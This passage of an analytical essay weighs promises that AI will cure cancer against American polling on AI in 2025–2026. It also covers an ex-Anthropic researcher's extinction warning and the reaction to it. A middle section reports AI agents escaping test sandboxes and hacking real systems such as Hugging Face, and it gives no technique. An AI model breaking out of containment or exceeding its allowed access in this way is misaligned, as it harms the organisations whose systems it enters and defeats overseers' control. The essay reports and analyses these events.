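A month later, the US government set its own deadline. *The U.S. just bet $1 billion* (Roytburg, 2025) reported on a plan to use AI supercomputers to turn most cancers from death sentences into manageable conditions within eight years, by late 2033. Trey Ideker, a scientist quoted in the article, thought AI and large datasets could make "a massive dent in cancer" in that time, but he didn't think AI alone would solve it.

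These people mean different things by a cure. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, explains that Hassabis has in mind specialised tools that speed up the search for drugs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has promoted the story of a man who used ChatGPT to help arrange a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer. ChatGPT helped the owner find people and techniques that could extend the dog's life, but it did not make the vaccine or cure the dog. Amodei is counting on a far more capable general system than any that existed when he wrote.

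Epidemiologists sometimes call a cancer cured when patients who have survived five years are statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. By that standard, finding tumours earlier would count as progress. Demsas notes that almost everyone with localised breast cancer survives five years, compared with about a third of patients whose cancer has spread. This gap exaggerates the benefit of screening, because people whose cancer is found earlier live longer after diagnosis even if treatment makes no difference. She also cites the MASAI trial, in which AI-assisted screening contributed to a 12% reduction in cancers discovered between screenings. That is a real medical gain, but the public probably won't celebrate it as they did the Salk vaccine, when church bells rang.

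### How Amodei arrived at five to ten years

Amodei starts by asking how much faster a task would go with more intelligence. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days. Cells grow at their own speed, good data is scarce, living systems are complicated, and laws restrict what researchers may do to people. Developing a cancer cure may therefore take some minimum time, however clever the researchers are.

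He then argues that a small number of major discoveries, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, arguably more than half. He counts about one a year and believes they could come ten times as often with many more talented researchers. Five to ten years at that pace would produce 50 to 100 discoveries, which would take 50 to 100 years at the present rate.

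The tenfold figure is a guess, but Amodei gives reasons for it. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could have come much sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He stops at tenfold because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

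The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. After a discovery, it is easy to see that the clues were there for years. Clues that led nowhere are mostly forgotten, so nobody knows how many of those a larger group of brilliant researchers would also have followed.

Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle to such a fast timetable. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but thinks trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a large study to detect such a small benefit. A drug with a dramatic effect could be approved much faster, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 were, in nine months.

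COVID-19 vaccines were unusually easy to test, however, because so many people were catching the disease that a trial could compare infections in the vaccine and placebo groups within months. Amodei is especially excited about drugs that would prevent cancer, but researchers testing one would have to wait years to see who became ill. He hopes that better laboratory models or simulations will shorten the wait.

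His forecast for cancer also requires more than a century of progress at the present rate. He says that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. At that rate, a 95% reduction would take about 148 years. Compressing 50 to 100 years of this trend into a decade would cut the death rate by 64% to 87%, and the rest of the 95% would have to come from progress beyond the trend. Some of the past decline also happened because people quit smoking, which AI biologists could not have sped up.

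### Javorsky's reply

Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. She is therefore not a neutral critic, but she has worked on clinical trials and founded medical start-ups. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) recalls looking up the five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer when her father was diagnosed with the disease, which later killed him. It was 20%. When she looked again 14 years later, it was 21.9%.

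She argues that a lack of intelligence is not what holds back cancer research. By some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed roughly flat. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), she added that there are already more scientists than laboratory benches and funding can support. If so, millions of AI biologists would mostly add to the number of researchers waiting for laboratory space.

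The point about benches is her best argument, because it applies even if AI becomes as capable as Amodei expects. His essay contains a partial answer. He imagines AI running laboratory robots and inventing better ways to measure what happens in cells, so that each experiment reveals more. That would ease the shortage over time, but somebody would still have to build and pay for the laboratories.

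Her figures on medical knowledge are less persuasive. Rapid growth in publications does not mean more discoveries of the kind Amodei has in mind, and he would agree that ordinary research has produced few of these. She also writes that the growth in knowledge has not significantly reduced cancer deaths. That is true of oesophageal cancer, but the American death rate for cancer as a whole has fallen by about a third since 1991.

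Javorsky also thinks that AI is poorly suited to biology, because it does best when the rules are complete and it learns at once whether it has succeeded, as in chess. In medicine, the rules are incomplete and the result of a treatment may not be clear for years. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform much else, similarly told Demsas that language models are good at tasks whose results people can verify, and that curing cancer involves many tasks whose results they can't. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are consistent with this view, since a computer can check a proof, whereas a cancer drug has to be tested in patients.

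Money is another part of her case. The National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget was $7.2 billion, which is 1.3% of the $540 billion that she says private investors were projected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The comparison shows how little public money goes to cancer research, but not that AI took money from it. Most of those investors hope to profit from many uses of AI and might never have funded a cancer laboratory. Biotechnology's share of venture funding, which she puts at a 20-year low, is better evidence, although AI may not be the only reason for that.

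Even a successful cure may not reach everyone. Demsas cites sources saying that antiviral drugs cure about 95% of hepatitis C patients who take them, but that two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment. This is a counterexample to Amodei's claim that new medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally get used once they exist. If a cancer cure spread as slowly as hepatitis C treatment, many families would hear of it on the news long before it helped anyone they knew.

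Javorsky is optimistic about specialised medical AI, which she expects to help doctors read mammograms, predict whether a drug will be toxic, and check during an operation whether the surgeon has removed all of a tumour. But she opposes using cancer to justify a race to build superintelligence. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of this in *F Cancer*. Tristan Harris, who interviewed her, said the promise is so powerful in politics because, if superintelligence will cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down is in effect letting people die.

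### What Americans hope for

Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's (Anthropic, 2026). This is well above the 18% or so that each item would have received if everyone had chosen at random. Helping people with disabilities came second at 36%.

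The survey also found that 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about people losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. Anthropic warns against comparing the 64% worried about job loss with the 48% who hoped for cures. People could choose only three hopes, but they could say they were worried about any number of 20 harms, and "somewhat worried" counted. Some of those who left cures out of their top three may still have wanted them.

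The least common fear, at 27%, was that a rogue AI would destroy civilisation, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. The most popular hope matched the promise of cures. Neither result measures how many people believe the forecasts of extinction or cures. Respondents could hope for a cure without expecting one, and they did not have to say whether AI would cure cancer within ten years.

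Anthropic benefits when people are hopeful about AI, but it also published unflattering results. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put holding companies legally liable for harm among their top three answers.

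An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 found that 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, but only 17% expected a positive effect on the United States. The table gives the results by group, from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| | Positive for medical research | Positive for the US | Negative for the US |
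|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 17% | 42% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 31% | 11% | 46% |
| Used it once or a few times | 52% | 15% | 47% |
| Used it many times or almost daily | 72% | 23% | 34% |
| Aged 18–29 | 43% | 9% | 53% |
| Aged 65 and over | 63% | 21% | 32% |

At least 40% of Americans must have been hopeful about medical research without expecting AI to be good for the country. This minimum assumes that all of the 17% who expected AI to be good for the country were also positive about its effect on medicine. The totals don't show how many of the 40% were pessimistic about the country, because 32% of all respondents expected equal amounts of good and harm and 9% were not sure. Among frequent users, 72% were positive about AI's effect on medicine and 34% were negative about its effect on the country. These shares add up to 106%, so at least 6% of frequent users held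 both views.

Among both Democrats and Republicans, 57% were hopeful about medical research. Young adults were the least hopeful, perhaps because fewer of them have been seriously ill, but they were also more negative about AI in general.

In April 2025, 59% of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm for "medical advances" and 24% thought the opposite, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked about "health care" instead, and 43% expected more good while 45% expected more harm (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

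Much of that apparent drop in medical optimism is probably due to the change in wording. The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points on daily life and 10 on education, the two questions that Quinnipiac repeated, but by 21 on the medical questions. The 2025 question asked about "medical advances," which suggests new treatments and is closer to the cures that AI companies are promising. "Health care" also includes hospital bills and insurance, and 71% of Americans in 2025 were uncomfortable with AI screening health insurance claims.

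In 2026, Quinnipiac University also asked people whom they would rely on to read medical scans if researchers had proved an AI tool more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Even with such proof, most people would apparently be unwilling to do without a doctor.

### Why hope for cures has not improved the overall judgement

Medicine is only one of the things people consider when they judge AI, so someone could be very hopeful about AI in medicine and still find more to dislike than to like. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life across its two 2026 surveys, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected a positive effect than a negative one. For jobs, 12% expected a positive effect and 58% a negative one; for personal privacy, 6% and 69%. A different list of areas might have produced a more even result.

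Worry about jobs may affect public opinion of AI most. In its 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. In the same age group, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points, the largest increase in any age group, and the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. These changes happened together, but that does not prove that worry about jobs caused the others.

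Gallup also has some evidence that people can think AI is getting better at medicine without liking it more. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI is worse than people at giving medical advice fell by five percentage points, mostly because more people thought it was about as good. The share who thought AI did more harm than good was almost the same in both years.

Many people also doubt that AI companies are on their side. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, only 5% thought that the people leading AI development represented their interests, although 54% said they did not know enough to say. In households earning over $200,000 a year, 60% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% in households earning less than $50,000. Many people on low incomes may doubt that they would share in AI's benefits, including an expensive new treatment.

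Data centres have made some of AI's drawbacks local and immediate. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Among opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Supporters mainly expected jobs and tax revenue. Neither list of reasons included medical research, so the poll doesn't show whether anyone accepted Altman's argument that more computing power might cure cancer.

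Opposition rose quickly during the year, from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, in Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys that asked about data centres without specifying AI ones. The second round reached 93% of the people who had taken part in the first. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points, plus or minus about 3.5 points. Opposition among Republicans, who had been the most favourable, rose from 39% to 54%.

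Among the same people, the share who were negative about AI's effect on the country fell slightly, from 42% to 39%, which could be due to chance. Opinions of data centres and AI can therefore change separately, at least over four months. Annenberg did not repeat its question on medical research, so its surveys can't show whether hopes for medicine changed as opposition to data centres grew.

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are organised, so the results probably overstate national opposition. But they show that people cared enough about the issue to vote on it, which an ordinary poll can't establish.

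The promise of a cure is a weak argument for persuading a town to accept a data centre. Residents would notice higher electricity bills or noise within a year or two, whereas even Amodei's most optimistic timetable puts most of the medical benefits in the 2030s. A town that refuses the data centre would still get any cure, so its residents can want AI to cure cancer and vote against the data centre without contradicting themselves.

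### Other countries

The divide between the West and other regions in Gallup's 37-country poll also appears in Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Cancer is common and frightening in all of these regions, so the wish for a cure is unlikely to explain much of the difference. People in fast-growing economies may associate new technology with rising incomes, and may have more confidence in those who control it. But comparing national averages can't separate these explanations from differences in how people answer surveys.

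### Whether hearing the promise changes minds

None of these surveys measures the effect of the promise itself. People who are already hopeful about AI may pay more attention when its developers talk about cancer. A proper test would randomly assign people to read a message about cures, a message about something else such as jobs or safety rules, or nothing. It would compare their overall judgement of AI and their trust in AI companies, and preferably repeat the comparison some weeks later.

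Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction warnings had part of this design, since one group read headlines about AI's benefits. But the experiments did not test the promise of cures against a competing message, and the results don't show whether good medical news would make anyone trust an AI company.

The promise could backfire. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he had said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that dwell on them "can come off like propagandists". Only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology, so a listener might become more hopeful about medicine but also more suspicious of the person making the promise.

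## Security incidents and an extinction warning, July–October 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In September, a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned that the industry was risking everyone's lives, and his post spread far more widely than earlier warnings from people in his position. These events are the closest thing to a public alarm about AI so far. Polls that month found widespread fear of AI, but answers to the few questions also asked earlier in the year had changed little overall.

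### The break-ins and the July letter

AI companies often test what their models can do in a "sandbox", a computer environment meant to isolate them from real systems. That summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

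Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, writes that the OpenAI incident gave people a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. The break-ins therefore had signal value, regardless of how much damage they did. Until then, people who warned about losing control of AI had to rely mostly on arguments and laboratory experiments.

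In July, after the OpenAI escape, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, had a financial interest in faster development.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

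Senior colleagues quickly backed him. Evan Hubinger leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, which study how to make AI systems behave as intended. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Coxon gave interviews to major news organisations the same day, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

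The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Forlini reported over 150 million by 10 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his announcement drew about one million views in its first 48 hours.

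These figures measure how often X displayed a post, not how many people read it or agreed with it. Lichtenberg at one point treats the views as 100 million separate accounts, but one person can view a post several times, and many users live outside the United States. Even so, repeat views can't explain a sixteenfold difference from Leike's post.

Some journalists thought the post was too vague to be useful. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "fomenting fear" without evidence of specific negligence that anyone could correct, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini agreed that he should have been more specific, but thought he had made it easier for other researchers to speak. She also noted that he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, so he did not stand to profit from the company's coming IPO.

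Coxon's colleagues were well placed to confirm his main claim, which was about what AI researchers believe, but that does not settle whether the researchers are right. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and nobody can check it against past cases, as engineers can with the failure rate of a booster seal.

### The political response

Politicians in both American parties reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg writes that neither the earlier resignations nor the July letter had produced such a fast response from both sides.

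President Donald Trump, by contrast, argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). By then, even some heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The warning was plainly a focusing event for politicians, as the 2023 warnings had been, but we need polls from before and after it to tell whether it changed public opinion.

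### Opinion before and after, question by question

The most useful poll, published by Quinnipiac University on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The combined 73% made headlines. But 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, compared with 55% in March, and 34% expected more good both times.

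A two-point difference between polls of this size could easily be due to chance, so the summer's events apparently had no large effect on people's expectations for their own lives. The share expecting more harm had risen much more, by 11 points, in the year to March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

Quinnipiac compared its result on daily life with March's but gave no earlier figure for human survival. Its survival result is 27 points higher than that of YouGov's April 2023 poll, in which 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race, but the questions are too different to show that concern has risen. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a much weaker idea than YouGov's "cause the end of the human race", so more people can be expected to say they are concerned about it.

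Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm by themselves. Even after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into computers, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because people can worry about both.

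Opinion on the speed of AI development is easier to compare, because several pollsters had asked about it before the summer. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an Associated Press and NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought so, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

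The similarity may hide some movement. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while AP-NORC's three answers added up to 99%. If AP-NORC did not offer "not sure", undecided people had to choose one of the three, which should have raised the share saying "too fast". Instead, the share saying "about right" was eight points higher than in Pew's poll, and "too slow" was six points higher. The difference isn't evidence of rising alarm, and it may only mean that undecided people preferred the milder answers.

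The table shows the closest comparisons. YouGov's question on extinction can't isolate the effect of the summer, because its earlier figures come from 2023.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew Research Center, then Labow) | 63% (February 2026) | 64% (September 2026) |
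| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

### Whether people wanted to stop AI

The polling firm Public First polled Americans online for Politico on 13–15 September, less than a week after Coxon's post. It found that 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one, and 7% none. These figures come from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), which has the fullest breakdown. Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, but its first two groups add up to the 63% given in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026).

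The title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates these answers, because someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction may not be frightened by it. The poll also came during the most intense week of news coverage, when many people had just heard that Anthropic employees put the risk at 10%.

Among Politico's respondents, 48% agreed with pausing the development of more advanced systems, and 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. When asked to choose, 43% would accept the US falling behind other countries in AI to make the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk to stay ahead.

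Support for a pause was no higher than in 2023, when polls had found majorities in favour, although the pause proposed then was for six months, which is easier to accept than an open-ended one. In autumn 2025, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey for the Future of Life Institute, had also found just under two-thirds in favour of a pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause, and the safety condition makes a pause more attractive.

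Slowing AI development was more popular than stopping it. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 47% chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9% were opposed.

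The demand for regulation also predated the summer. In the Annenberg survey of February and March, 65% said that the government had done too little. People had more reason to want safety rules after the summer, but the 86% can't be read as an increase because pollsters had not asked about independent standards in the same words before.

Trust in the leaders of AI companies was low. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, and 45% had none. According to Labow, 39% of Americans trusted neither major political party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democratic Party more and 21% trusted the Republican Party more.

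### Liberals and conservatives move apart

The clearest change is in liberals' fear of extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change would have been about eight points before weighting, so liberals do seem to have become more worried.

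YouGov surveys people who have signed up to answer questions for small rewards. Roser left out polls of this kind when he compared surveys on AI, because they can be very misleading. His example is a volunteer poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Since YouGov recruited volunteers both times, its polls are probably better evidence that opinion changed than of the exact level.

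Other polls from 2026 also found a political divide, but its size varied. In June, before the break-ins made news, Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, as Roser reports. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious on 18–21 September. Calling the risks very serious is a stronger opinion than being more concerned than excited, which could account for some of the wider gap.

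Polls on the pace of AI suggest that Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions over the summer. Between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. The gap grew from five points to 22, mostly because fewer Republicans said "too quickly".

Part of that change may come from how the question was worded. AP-NORC asked about AI technology "in the U.S.", which could have reminded Republicans of competition with China, a higher priority for them than for Democrats. YouGov's own results also moved without any obvious cause. Three weeks before the early June poll, 71% of all Americans said in response to a similar YouGov question that AI was moving too fast, a higher share than the June results by party imply.

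Attitudes to Trump are another plausible explanation. He opposed slowing AI down, and Republicans may have followed him while Democrats reacted against him. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. Democrats' confidence that the government could regulate AI had also fallen sharply after he took office, and people are more frightened of a dangerous technology when they distrust whoever is supposed to control it. But not all Republican leaders dismissed the danger, as Cruz's reaction to Coxon shows.

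Differences in experience with AI are a less convincing explanation. In March 2026, 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones (YouGov, 2026). This might make liberals more fearful if familiarity calms people, but in YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users of AI were more worried about extinction than people who never used it.

The split also doesn't appear in every study. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies decision-making, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its statistical model, which included several personal characteristics, explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people. Overall concern includes issues such as jobs and privacy, so liberals and conservatives could be equally worried about AI in general but disagree about extinction.

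### Whether the concern lasted

None of these pollsters appears to have repeated its September questions by the end of November, so nobody can tell whether fear of extinction faded with the news coverage. In the latest national survey, conducted by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October, 17% of 2,545 adults thought AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% thought it "extremely good". That is a very negative result a month after Coxon's post, but there is no earlier result to compare it with.

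Roser compared the Ipsos poll with four others in November, and all five found more negative than positive views of AI. The other four took place between March and July, before Coxon resigned and mostly before the break-ins became known. Americans were already negative about AI, so October's result could just continue that mood.

Concern also appears to be rising outside the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the week of warnings in September. As in America, an increase measured that week could have been temporary.

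### Belief without priority

People who believe in a danger may still not consider it important when they vote. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before these events. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

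These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates imprecise, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether voters named it as a top issue.

These voters may still fear AI. People could name only two issues, so somebody struggling to pay the rent may have chosen prices and health care. Some may have called extinction likely without much thought, since saying so to a pollster has no consequences for them. Others may feel they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, compared AI to "The Terminator" and said he had no way to control what happened. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

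Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger from AI will stay theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that Americans opposed overturning Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court decision that had protected abortion rights, but did not show how much overturning it would hurt Republicans until the Court did so in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue.

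The events of September could have tested this prediction, but The Argument does not seem to have published later results. The closest substitute is AP-NORC's September poll, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But respondents could give every goal the top rating, so the poll does not show how AI compares with inflation or crime. The break-ins were also far from the personal experience Jain had in mind, because few Americans could have noticed any effect on their own lives.

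### An availability cascade

Leike and Sharma had given warnings much like Coxon's, so the content of his post does not easily explain its reach. Lichtenberg considers two explanations. One is the availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible because people hear it more often. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described it in a 1999 article.

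The process starts because people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. When someone expresses a fear in public, others can call it to mind more easily, so it seems more likely to them. Some of them repeat it, and more people hear it. Kuran and Sunstein thought two pressures kept this going. People who know little about a subject reasonably treat other people's beliefs as evidence, and people who have doubts may keep quiet, or even join in, to avoid seeming foolish or uncaring.

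A simple example shows how the first pressure can go wrong. Suppose several people take turns saying whether they think a danger is real, and each has a private hunch that is right slightly more often than not. The first two say yes. The third has the opposite hunch but is outnumbered, so says yes too. The fourth hears three people agree, although the third only copied the first two. Everyone after that has good reason to agree, whatever their own hunch, so a hundred endorsements could rest on the judgement of two people.

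A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a sound one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what he wrote. Whether a message spreads widely can also depend on small accidents, such as the hour someone posts it or which popular accounts share it first.

Hubinger and Benton work at Anthropic and could compare Coxon's account with their own experience, so their agreement added information instead of just repeating his claims. Most people who shared the post added none, since few of them would have known what happens inside an AI laboratory.

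### A prepared audience

The rival explanation is that earlier events had made the public ready to listen. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and hardly anyone was protesting against data centres. By September 2026, people had read about the break-ins, many feared for their jobs, and opposition to data centres was widespread. Lichtenberg dates the turn against data centres to February and March 2026, when several trackers shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition. He also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77% were worried about higher electricity rates.

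Over the summer, before Coxon posted his warning, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them. This may help explain why politicians responded to his warning so quickly.

Opposition to data centres is less closely linked to concern about extinction than Lichtenberg's account suggests, since it grew in Annenberg's surveys without any rise in pessimism about AI's effect on the country. The break-ins are more plausibly linked to that concern, because they resembled the loss of control that Coxon warned about.

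The July letter is a rough test of whether a prepared audience is enough to produce a stir like September's. Its signatories were far more senior than Coxon, the OpenAI escape was recent, and Americans had already turned against data centres, yet the political response did not match the one in September. However, a request for tools to pace development is much less dramatic than a warning that everyone could die by 2030. Further incidents also came to light between July and September, so the audience was not quite the same.

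Polls give only limited support to the cascade explanation. Attention to the warning grew as people passed it on. If belief had spread through the population in the same way, alarm would probably have risen generally, yet expectations of harm in daily life and opinions on speed hardly changed. Fear of extinction might still have risen during those weeks, but no pollster published answers to the same question from just before and just after them. Conservatives' concern has held steady since 2023, which suggests that repetition did not persuade everyone, although a cascade can also spread within one political group without reaching others.

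As Lichtenberg says, the two explanations are compatible, because a cascade starts more easily when people are already worried. The most likely account is that the break-ins and existing distrust made some warning likely to spread, and that timing, plain language and luck helped make it Coxon's. A daily tracking poll could have tested this by showing whether fear rose only after the post and fell once people stopped sharing it.

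### An experiment in persuasion at Harvard

An argument can also change people's minds. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, six months before Coxon resigned. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

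Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, but the average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

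People who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed most. Nine of the 15 moved up, none moved down, and their average rose by 12 points. The average rose by ten points among those with moderate knowledge and by three among those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up, but these numbers are too small to show that the event made experts less worried.

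If this pattern holds more widely, an extinction warning should most affect people who have never considered the idea, and affect them less each time they hear it. That might help explain why American concern about AI rose so much in 2023 and why overall opinion moved so little in September 2026. But the Harvard talk gave people an hour of argument and discussion, while most people saw Coxon's warning in a post or a short news item.

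The audience was also far from typical. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it began was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question. Beforehand, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. A general audience might react differently, or not at all.

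The study's design does not rule out other explanations for the increase. No comparison group heard a different talk, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt they should report a higher number, even anonymously. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 could not be matched to a second one, and they may have been less impressed than the rest. Soares also helped write the study of his own talk. The second survey was taken as the audience was leaving, with no later follow-up, so the increase could have disappeared within a week.

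## Whether an actual cure would win the public over

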